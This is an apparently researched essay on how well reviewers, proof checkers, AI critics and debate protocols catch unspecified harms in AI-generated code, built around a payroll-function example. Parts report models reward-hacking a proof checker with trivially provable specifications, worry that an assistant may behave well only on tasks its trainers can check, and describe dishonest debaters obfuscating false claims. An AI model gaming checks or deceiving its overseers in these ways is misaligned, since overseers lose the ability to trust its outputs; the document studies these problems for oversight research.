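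Their most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down. Reviewers can then criticise the assumptions, and a program can monitor whether they still hold. The paper's self-driving car example includes such monitors, which switch the car to a backup system if conditions change. A similar monitor could stop the payroll export if the company started sending its logs to an outside contractor. But an assumption that nobody has noticed will be missing from the model, just as an unknown unknown is missing from a hazard list.

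Proofs take a lot of work to write, and the authors hope that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science will write most of them. A reviewer would not have to trust those systems, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof. So AI could most safely take over the part of the work that is already easy to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should also learn their world models from experience, in a form that a program can analyse. The paper does not test this proposal, which aims to detect departures from "intended specifications" that somebody has to supply.

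### What a proof checker accepts

Nobody has yet tested guaranteed safe AI as a whole on anything like an open check. The evidence is better for a much narrower task, writing formal specifications for small programs.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a faulty specification. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list. Its specification contains a condition called "MaxCorrect", but the condition only requires the result to be zero or more. The specification's author forgot to require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. A program that always returns 0 meets the condition, so the proof checker correctly accepts it, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 when given 5, 3 and 7.

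Such a crude omission is easy to spot, but others are less obvious. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires only that the number is at the reported position. If the program searches for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, this specification accepts the position of the last 20 as well as the first. A reader who checks each condition separately can miss the omission, because a correct program satisfies all of them.

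Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI models could turn problems described in English into formal specifications, using 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They checked that each specification accepted correct inputs and outputs and rejected incorrect ones, many of which came from competitors' attempts to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test in 77.8% of tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every correct example in 76.6% of tasks, but in about a fifth of all tasks they failed only because they also accepted something incorrect.

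A model that could write a correct program didn't always write a correct specification. In one comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote ordinary code that solved 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones. Newer models may well do better, but these were short, self-contained problems with clear answers. How the payroll function relates to the rest of the company is much harder to describe.

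A high acceptance rate from a proof checker can therefore mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of 164 short problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a condition in a separate specification, and 94.7% stated no condition on their results. For those, the checker had established basic facts, such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. The model's instructions followed this pattern, so the figures reflect what "verified" meant in that method more than the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a proof without a separate specification can also be meaningful.

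They then tested their own method, which requires this link to a separate specification. Of the fully verified programs, 11.48% in one set of problems and 14.82% in another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translating the programs or in the tests themselves could also contribute. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 passed further checks that included testing the specification itself. Many of the other programs may be correct, but their proofs are weaker evidence of that than they appear to be.

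Training can make the problem worse. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. Rewarding the largest model for valid syntax and for specifications the proof checker accepted raised the acceptance rate from 62.9% to 92.6%, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference version rose only from 34.2% to 37.3%. The models had learned to write conditions that were easy to prove, some as trivial as "500 is at most 5,000". For a program that finds a princess in a grid, one model's specification required only that the reported coordinates lie within a certain range, not that the princess is there.

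Rewarding specifications for being as strong as the reference raised that share to 55.3%, while acceptance fell to 85.9%. This remedy works only where a reference specification already exists. Deriving specifications from finished code is also risky, because they can include the code's faults. A specification that accurately described the faulty payroll function would include writing each employee's whole record to a log, so the function would satisfy it.

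Human specialists make similar mistakes, though apparently less often. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied 2,005 verification set-ups from 24 software projects in C and Rust. They found errors in the stated properties or conditions of 35. One set-up was supposed to confirm that a block of data had not changed, but it saved the block's address instead of its contents, so the check compared the data with itself and could never fail.

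### Too strict, or whatever the tool checks

A specification can also be too strict. Yin and colleagues tested checking programs written by 19 AI models on 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 payroll functions were faulty, its programs would accept about three faulty functions and reject about 310 good ones.

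A low rate of missed attacks can therefore be misleading. On tasks that involved changing stored data, programs written by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted none of the deliberate attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. Many of these false rejections may be fairly easy to fix. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Testing such a program on one known valid solution would expose the problem. It is harder to find out whether a program also accepts valid solutions that its author didn't think of.

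People who use a verification tool sometimes leave part of the specification to its developers. Kolyakov and colleagues studied the built-in checks of two tools, CBMC for C and Kani for Rust, which test for common faults such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory. Projects enabled 96.9% of CBMC's default checks and all of Kani's. They enabled 52.8% of the CBMC checks that users have to switch on themselves, and none of Kani's. The tool's initial settings therefore seem to strongly affect which built-in checks projects use, though most projects also wrote properties of their own. The default checks would not detect password hashes in a log, because writing a valid string to a valid file is not a memory error.

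### Where the open check goes

These methods can turn a large part of an open check into a specified one. The company doesn't need to list every route by which password hashes could leak if it denies the function access to them, or proves that the hashes don't affect anything the function writes. This works because somebody has identified the data to protect and can describe all the places where the function could put it. A requirement of "no serious harm" specifies neither, so somebody still has to notice that salaries matter as well as passwords, that timing can carry information, or that doing nothing on payday is harmful.

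That judgement then applies to the allow-list, the trusted cases, the auxiliary goals, the world model or the specification instead of to each output. This helps because a company that reviews 1,000 versions of its payroll function can't give each one a week of expert attention, but it can spend a week looking for gaps in the specification it uses for all of them. It can also test the specification with deliberately faulty outputs, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but only with faults that somebody has thought of.

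The disadvantage is that one omission then affects every version. A generator trained to pass the check may learn to exploit the omission, much as the models in *Re:Form* learned to write empty conditions. If an AI system also writes the specification, somebody has to review it too. The specification may be much shorter than the code, and the condition about password hashes takes only a sentence, but the reviewer still has to do an open check to decide whether that sentence leaves out a serious harm.

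## Experiments with human reviewers told or not told what to look for

Researchers can plant flaws to test how much reviewers miss when they aren't told what to look for, and how much a hint would help. The closest studies come from software security, where reviewers check code, and from medicine, where they check scans and written reports.

### A password in an error log

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested reviewers on a flaw much like the one in the payroll function. They wrote 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website and planted two security vulnerabilities. If a database query fails, the code writes the whole query to an error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The code also hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break fairly quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand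 found both flaws.

In the main experiment, 150 people reviewed the code online, and 71% of them had at least three years of professional experience as developers. Braz and colleagues assigned them at random to four groups. The first group got no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a guide by OWASP, a software security foundation. The other had seven questions, all relevant to this code.

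| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

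Across the three groups given the security instruction, 46% of developers found the logged password and 62% found the weak hash. Only one of the 33 developers not given the instruction found the logged password. That person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs, so in a sense they had already been told what to look for.

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This figure is an *odds ratio*. The odds of success are the number of people who succeeded divided by the number who failed. Of the 117 developers with the security instruction, 84 found at least one flaw and 33 found neither. Of the 33 without it, eight found one and 25 found neither. So the odds ratio is

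(84/33) / (8/25) ≈ 8

At least one flaw was found by 72% of the instructed developers, three times the 24% rate among the others. The instructed developers were also about 15 times as likely to find the logged password. But that figure depends heavily on a single success among the 33 other developers, whose true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

Even a threefold difference is large for such a vague hint. "Security" covers hundreds of weaknesses, and the instruction did not mention logs or hashing, so a specification apparently doesn't have to be exact to help a reviewer.

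The instruction probably worked mainly by redirecting attention. When the researchers revealed the flaws and asked people why they had missed the logged password, those who hadn't received the instruction most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been thinking about the code's structure and readability. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 182 developers. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on in a review, but once the survey brought security up, 111 said they always consider it. The experiment suggests that the first answer is closer to what developers do.

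In an earlier study by Braz and other colleagues, developers reviewed code that contained a common vulnerability, and many missed it. After the researchers told them it was there, a significant number of those who had missed it found it, but some might have found it on a second reading anyway. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because each developer reviewed the code only once.

### Why the checklists added so little

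Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the instruction to look for security issues. This is surprising, because both contained questions relevant to the planted flaws. The developers also had to mark each question "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and got a warning if they left any unanswered.

Part of the explanation may be that people did not use the checklists as intended. A few said they read theirs only after finishing the review, or didn't consider it at all. Others benefited. One developer had overlooked the data going into the log, but went back to check after reading the relevant question. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped.

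The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Of the developers given the seven-question list, 68% found the weak hash, compared with 61% of those given only the instruction. With 41 people in each group, the list's true effect on that share could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 28.

But a checklist can't do much for someone who lacks the knowledge to answer its questions. Among people who had a checklist and still missed the weak hash, the most common explanation was that they didn't know enough. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. MD5's weakness had been public for years, but this developer was unaware of it, and neither the word "security" nor the checklist supplied that fact.

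Developers seem to have missed the flaw for two reasons. Some would have recognised the problem but were thinking about something else, and naming a category helped them. Others looked in the right place and saw nothing wrong, so they needed someone to tell them that MD5 is weak, which is much closer to naming the exact hazard.

Even with the instruction, more than half of the developers missed the logged password. Suppose that 5% of payroll functions write secrets to a log and the rest are harmless. If a reviewer finds 3% of the faulty ones, a function that passes still has a 4.9% chance of being faulty. If the reviewer finds 46%, the chance is 2.8%. Two reviewers who each find 46% would lower it to 1.5%, but only if whether one misses a fault is independent of whether the other does.

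Braz and colleagues counted how many developers found the two planted flaws, but not how often developers objected to harmless code. People who know that a researcher is interested in security may simply object to more things, including harmless code.

### What radiologists miss while looking for something else

Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a basketball team passes the ball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

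In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist read five scans, and the last one contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of these 20 had looked directly at it.

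Radiologists don't need to find gorillas, so missing one could be a sign of efficient work. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) instead used abnormalities that matter to patients. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of chest scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, the radiologists answered questions about that scan, including whether it showed signs of breast cancer. Thirty-three (66%) had missed the mass and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes. These figures may be slightly too low, because a few radiologists who answered "yes" to the cancer question had just said they noticed no other medically relevant findings.

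The researchers then showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists. This group had to choose the abnormalities they saw from a list that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one person (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either in the normal scan.

Williams and colleagues describe the second task as a search for a broader range of abnormalities. But it named both abnormalities that the first group had missed, so it was more like a short hazard list with the right entries than a broad category such as "security". The comparison is also less reliable than the one between the groups of developers, because the researchers recruited the second group separately and tested it online, with two scans instead of seven. The difference for the lymph nodes had borderline statistical significance, but the gap for the breast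 mass was so large that the differences in recruitment and testing probably don't explain it.

The list may have prompted some false alarms too. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists also selected pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the abnormalities in the scan.

Similar gaps appear in studies of routine work. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Garg and colleagues of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, or areas of damage. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found the lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average (about 93%). Since all 60 patients had lesions, the comparison can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

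*Worthwhile or Not?* illustrates this drawback of a targeted search. Routine reports on brain scans had mentioned only four of 71 possible aneurysms, weak spots in blood vessels, that expert readers later identified. An AI tool looking for aneurysms flagged 63 of the other 67. The expert readers thought that 29 of the 63 were certain or likely aneurysms, but that the other 34, more than half, were unlikely to be.

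A hint doesn't have to increase false alarms, though. In *Factors influencing the detection of treatable epileptogenic lesions on MRI*, Wehner, Weckesser and colleagues (2021) asked 111 doctors to look for lesions that cause epilepsy in up to 12 brain scans each. For half of the scans, the researchers told the doctors where in the brain the seizures probably started. The doctors found 60.4% of lesions with this hint and 50.9% without it. They also correctly reported no lesion in 69% of normal scans with the hint and 64% without it.

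The hint helped a lot with some lesions and little with others. It raised detection of damage to or inflammation of structures deep in the brain from 50% to 78%, but detection of misplaced clusters of nerve cells was about 30% with or without it. Doctors given the hint knew what kind of problem they were looking for and roughly where it was, but most still missed these clusters. As with the weak hash, the difficulty was probably recognising the problem, so directing their attention to it was not enough.

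### A stray sentence in a medical report

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) studied how doctors read text, which is closer to reviewing a written answer or plan. They gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities, say how serious they were and suggest what to do next. In one report, a passage about the patient's bones contained a sentence that did not belong. For 46 of the doctors, it was a statement that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*.

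Of the doctors whose report had the television quote, 33 (75%) noticed it. Only ten (22%) noticed the sentence about the pupils. People who tested the material in advance easily found the inserted text once the researchers told them to look for it. However, no group in the experiment itself received this instruction, so the experiment did not compare readers who were told what to look for with readers who were not.

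More doctors may have noticed the sentence about the pupils than mentioned it, because the researchers asked for abnormalities and the sentence described normal pupils. It was also harmless, although a stray sentence might be a sign that somebody had mixed up two patients' records. Still, a sentence in normal medical language is harder to spot in a medical report than one from a television script, even if it is about the wrong part of the body. Reviewers who rely on noticing things that look odd will probably do worst with errors that sound right.

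### When the specification names the wrong thing

Most of the people who missed the breast mass and the gorilla had a precise specification that covered something else. Their results apply more to a payroll reviewer who only has to check that the totals match the ledger than to one doing an open check for any serious harm.

A narrow task can cause even expert reviewers to miss other problems. Hults and colleagues mention a case in which researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to look for signs of an eye cancer and rule it out. Eleven missed signs that a metal object was poisoning the eye with iron.

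Tools that help with the specified task can make people more likely to miss other problems. In one of the experiments that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees guided a camera to a target inside a model of a head. Those who saw nearby arteries and nerves outlined on the screen navigated more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a stray screw or a dangerously exposed optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 who used an ordinary display. In a similar experiment, guidance also made people more likely to miss a surgical clip. In a third study, people watched a video of an operation, and the overlay made no difference. However, only 8% of those asked to count the instruments' movements noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who just watched.

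The best evidence against a large effect comes from another study by Williams and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues also describe. Radiologists looked at abdominal scans after learning that the patients would donate either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities.

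The instructions may explain why this result differs from the one for the breast mass. The radiologists had to report anything that concerned them, so checking the donor's organ was only part of their task. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists learn to search for problems unrelated to the main reason for a scan, and may have specific strategies for doing so. They may have used those strategies here because the instructions allowed it. The study was also fairly small and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Hults and colleagues report 37 readers in their text but 74 in their table.

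People told to report anything unusual can still miss it. In an online survey, researchers asked 699 anaesthetists and trainees to point out remarkable findings in patients' records. One chest X-ray had a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people (4.9%) reported it.

Hults and colleagues, who reviewed 14 papers, also argue that most of these studies do not clearly show inattentional blindness. Some experiments had more than one unexpected object, and somebody who has noticed one may start to look for others. The breast mass and the swollen lymph nodes appeared in the same scan, for example. Radiologists also half expect to find problems they weren't asked about, so they may have kept some attention free for them. Other papers do not explain exactly what counted as noticing, which can affect the results. In the experiment with the model of a head, only four of the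 32 participants said they had noticed anything unusual, but when the researchers asked about a screw, eight said they had noticed one.

These are good reasons to be careful about the psychological explanation, but they matter less for deciding how far to trust an open check. A patient whose tumour is missed is no better off if the cause was divided attention. A reviewer in an open check also knows that something may be wrong and has to divide their attention between many possibilities, so an experiment in which people half expected a problem may be more relevant than one in which they had no reason to expect it.

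The explanation does matter for choosing a remedy. According to Hults and colleagues, tests of attention and memory can help predict who will do well when people know a target might appear, but they hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. If most missed harms are unexpected, choosing more attentive reviewers won't help much. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers who have different tasks or expectations. For the payroll function, that could mean asking one person to check the pay and another to follow what happens to personal data.

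### Whether expertise helps

Experts are usually much better than other people at the task they trained for. In Wehner and colleagues' epilepsy experiment, neuroradiologists read 71% of the scans correctly, compared with 48% for neurologists. But being good at a specified check doesn't reliably make someone good at noticing other problems.

Radiologists who noticed the breast mass averaged 12.8 years' experience, and those who missed it averaged 12.1. Chest imaging specialists were no more likely to see it than the others, and neither were people who found more of the lung nodules. In the study by Kates and colleagues, senior doctors did somewhat better than trainees at noticing the misplaced sentences, but the difference was not significant.

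Experience seems to help in some cases. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. In other cases, experience may make people notice less. When medical students and anaesthetists watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists.

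Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, offer an explanation for results like the last one. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched. For half of each group, the final pair included a print with some ridges thickened to form a large gorilla. Nine of the 20 novices noticed it, but only two of the 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair. Ridge thickness depends on how hard a finger presses, so analysts learn to ignore it. This probably helps them match prints, and across the whole experiment they were right 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the novices.

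This result isn't very secure. The difference was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla without prompting. For a small gorilla near the edge of the print, the analysts did slightly better than the novices, but not significantly.

The pattern across these studies makes some sense if experience teaches people what to ignore as well as what to look for. Police officers learn that a gun matters wherever it is. An experienced programmer may have learned to skip logging lines because they rarely affect whether the code works. That habit saves time in most reviews but would be a disadvantage with the payroll function.

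### Harms that reviewers have no concept of

None of these experiments quite tests an open check, in which reviewers know they are looking for serious harm but not which kind. The developers in the group without special instructions had not been asked to look for serious harm, and could reasonably think that their job was to improve the code's structure. A fuller experiment would add a group told to look for serious harm, with no mention of security. I expect its results would fall between those of the other groups, because the instruction would give people a reason to think about more than readability but leave them to work out for themselves that a log could cause harm. The difference between 3% and 46% may therefore overstate how much worse reviewers do in an open check.

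In one respect, the experiments probably make open checks look easier than they are. The planted flaws were either problems the profession already knew about or objects irrelevant to the task. Braz and colleagues deliberately chose common vulnerabilities that a standard checklist covers, and the material was short enough to read in one sitting. Breast cancer is one of the most familiar diseases in medicine. The gorillas were strange but harmless, and reviewers already knew what a gorilla looks like.

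The researchers had good reason to choose familiar flaws. To show that reviewers missed a flaw because they weren't looking for it, an experiment has to show that they can find it when they look. This rules out harms that nobody in the profession would recognise, because telling reviewers to look for one would mean teaching them a new concept first. The experiments therefore can't measure how often reviewers would discover a hazard that is new to everyone.

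Researchers could partly address this by using a hazard that is familiar in one profession but not in another. For example, they could show programmers with no privacy training the two payroll files that reveal everyone's salary only when combined. Some programmers could get no hint, some the word "privacy", and some an explanation of how combining files can identify people. If the word "privacy" helped as much as "security" did, that would suggest people can work out an unfamiliar hazard from a broad category. One reason to doubt that it would is that some developers looked at MD5 and thought it was safe.

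## Experiments with AI reviewers and critics

A developer who believes MD5 is safe won't find the fault by looking at the code for longer, but may see it at once when somebody explains the problem. Jan Leike responds to doubts about open checks by saying that AI systems can explain such problems. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) admits that people are not good at finding every bug in a large program. But if a critic claims that a certain line fails on a certain input, a person can try that input and see whether the claim is true.

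The critic turns an open check into a specified one by supplying both the hazard and the evidence that the relation R requires. A payroll reviewer who had never thought about logs could then run the function on one invented employee and read the log.

Using AI critics is probably the strongest reply to the worry about unspecified harms, since the judge doesn't need to have thought of the hazard beforehand. But the critic has to find the flaw and report it, and the judge has to recognise the harm. Suppose critics find the flaw in 80% of harmful outputs, report 90% of the flaws they find, and convince the judge in 90% of those cases. The check then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65% of harmful outputs. If 5% of all outputs are harmful, about 1.8% of those that pass the check are still harmful.

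Leike worries that the critic may miss problems, and that people may not know when to trust a critic whose work they can't evaluate directly. He hopes people can first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to help them judge harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those. He also worries that an assistant might learn which tasks its trainers can check and do what they want only on those.

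### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) formalized the idea. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. In a debate about the payroll function, one system might claim that the function is safe, and its opponent might reply that it logs password hashes. If the first system answers that an earlier step removes the hashes, the opponent can ask the judge to look at the record just before the logging line, so the judge never has to read the rest of the code.

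They claim that a judge with polynomial time can settle questions in NP when one system supplies certificates, and every question in PSPACE, which probably includes many more, when two systems argue perfectly. Games show why a second system helps. If a game lasts 40 moves with 30 options at each, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play it, so nobody could write out a full winning strategy for a judge to read. But two perfect players can play the game once, and the judge only needs to know the rules to see who won.

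Irving and colleagues also tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy was 59.4% without the debaters and 88.9% when they chose the pixels.

In a debate between AI systems, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is wrong, when neither side can tell which. The honest debater then can't show the judge the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is wrong. This lets the estimator express doubt about a long argument without locating the error. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation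 as its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer much.

These theorems assume that the judge can settle the last small claim correctly. Debate can narrow a dispute from 10,000 lines of code to one line, but someone still has to know that a hash in a log is harmful. A verdict of "safe" also depends on the opponent's ability to find a flaw if there is one.

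### Warnings that nobody asked for

In an open check, a critic is most useful if it mentions dangers without being asked. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested this with 300 programming questions from Stack Overflow that contained insecure code but asked about something else. For half of the questions, people on the site had raised security in their replies, and Llama 3, Claude 3 and GPT-4 warned about the flaw in 22–40% of their answers. For the other half, nobody on the site had mentioned security, and the researchers rewrote the code so that the models were less likely to have seen it before. The models warned about the flaw in only 12–17% of those answers.

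Some of the questions contained the payroll fault. When the code wrote sensitive data to a log, 31% of the answers included a warning, compared with one answer in 18 for the rewritten questions.

These models are now several generations old, and the test measured what they reported unprompted while doing another task. Models do much better when asked for a security review. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) took 89 pieces of code that a formal tool had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The five models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

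Detection was about a quarter without a request to look for security problems and about four-fifths with one, but the request may not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different models, code and kinds of flaw. Sajadi and colleagues used short Python and JavaScript questions, while about three-quarters of the proven flaws in Blain and Noiseux's study were in C. Blain and Noiseux also showed the models only flawed code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Some models come close to doing that. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a small model flagged at least 97% of the harmless samples in tests for three common flaws. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool that identified the flaws, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

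Sajadi and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in a follow-up. They took 50 questions on which no model had given a warning and put them to GPT-4 again with an extra line. One version of the line just asked it to address security vulnerabilities, and the other described the particular flaw in words from a static analysis tool.

| Added to the question | Warnings on 25 original questions | Warnings on 25 rewritten questions |
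|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A request to address security vulnerabilities | 19 | 6 |
| A description of the flaw | 24 | 20 |

The zeros result from how the questions were selected, so the table exaggerates the benefit of a hint over no hint. The comparison between the two hints is fairer. The general request worked nearly as well as the description on the original questions, but produced less than a third as many warnings as the description on the rewritten ones. This resembles the experiment with human developers, where the word "security" helped people who already understood the flaw. However, GPT-4 could have repeated the description without understanding it.

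*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how different hints affected AI agents' ability to find and attack flaws in real software. Eight agents were given 25 systems containing 40 flaws that had earned rewards for the people who reported them. With no hint, the agents found a flaw and wrote a working attack in 0–12.5% of cases, depending on the agent. With the full report on a particular flaw, they succeeded in 32.5–67.5%. The report also helped them write the attack, so not all of the gain came from knowing where to look. When the hint named only the class of weakness, six agents found flaws worth more in rewards than they did with no hint, and two found flaws worth less.

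The public catalogue lists fewer than 1,000 classes of weakness, so a company could ask an agent to look for each in turn. At the study's average of about $3.30 per task with this hint, checking one system for every class would cost about $3,300. The agent would be working through a long hazard list, which would bring the false alarms that such lists produce.

Reported detection rates on *BountyBench* have since risen sharply. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that found 44 of the benchmark's 46 flaws (96%), compared with 20% for the best earlier result it reports. The system had to report each flaw but not exploit it, and the benchmark had been public for over a year, so the results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

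Telling newer models what to look for still seems to help them. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared open-ended instructions with ones that named types of vulnerability, and models generally detected more with the specific instructions. The effect varied between models. MiniMax did best with a simple general instruction and worst with a detailed specific one.

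While doing other work, current agents also fail to use some of what they know. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), leading agents copied insecure patterns from existing code into their own. When they later reviewed the result, they identified the vulnerabilities in 69.9% of reviews on average. In 76.5% of cases, they attributed the insecure choice to following the existing code. A separate review is therefore useful even when the reviewer knows no more than the generator.

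### Critics as assistants

In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained AI models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. According to Leike, the critiques helped with summaries written by AI systems, summaries written by people, and summaries that people had deliberately made subtly wrong.

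Leike recommends a general form of this experiment. Researchers take a real answer, plant a flaw in it, and randomly show reviewers either the original or the flawed version. Only some reviewers get an AI assistant. This measures how much the assistant helps on tasks where nobody has a full list of the correct answers. But Leike accepts that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. An assistant might also recognise the style of a planted flaw instead of the mistake itself.

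Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models can point out the flaws they recognise. They asked a model whether a summary contained a flaw, and separately asked it to write a critique that would convince a person. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not express as critiques. When reviewing the payroll function, such a model might rate the code as probably faulty without mentioning the log. This warning would give the judge no specific claim to test, so the judge would still have to do an open check.

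OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained the critic on these examples. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of one person and one critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

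More recent critics often supply a test as well as a description. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents wrote a short program to trigger each bug they found, and a person reran it before reporting anything to the software's maintainers. This is very close to Leike's arrangement. However, a person still had to decide whether the confirmed bugs mattered, and the researchers dropped 51 confirmed findings that did not merit a report.

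A critic may also find a flaw without being able to demonstrate it. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested AI agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best agent detected 47.5% of 120 known flaws. The researchers then used 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release, so the models could not have read about them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind these thefts, but none of the five agents that attempted the thefts completed one. A judge who accepted only claims backed by a working attack would therefore have rejected many correct claims.

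Other flaws have no faulty line for a critic to point to. *DREA* (2026), which tested a system for finding vulnerabilities in whole code repositories, reports that models did much better on flaws they could trace by following data through the code than on missing safeguards. The logging line in the payroll function is the easier kind, and a missing check on who is requesting the payroll file would probably be harder to find.

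### How many false alarms a judge can handle

On Leike's argument, each false alarm is easy to dismiss, but a critic may raise many of them. With one model, *DREA*'s system found 80% of the vulnerabilities and raised false alarms on 45% of the harmless samples. With another, it found 53% and raised false alarms on 28%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 payroll functions are faulty. At the first model's rates, the judge would see 40 correct alarms and about 428 false ones, which would take about two working weeks to check at ten minutes each. The second model would give about 27 correct alarms and 266 false ones. These would take less time to check, but about ten in eleven alarms would still be false.

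Open-ended requests can make this worse. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, half of the models wrote their longest lists of findings when given the least detailed instruction, and one report by Claude listed 48.

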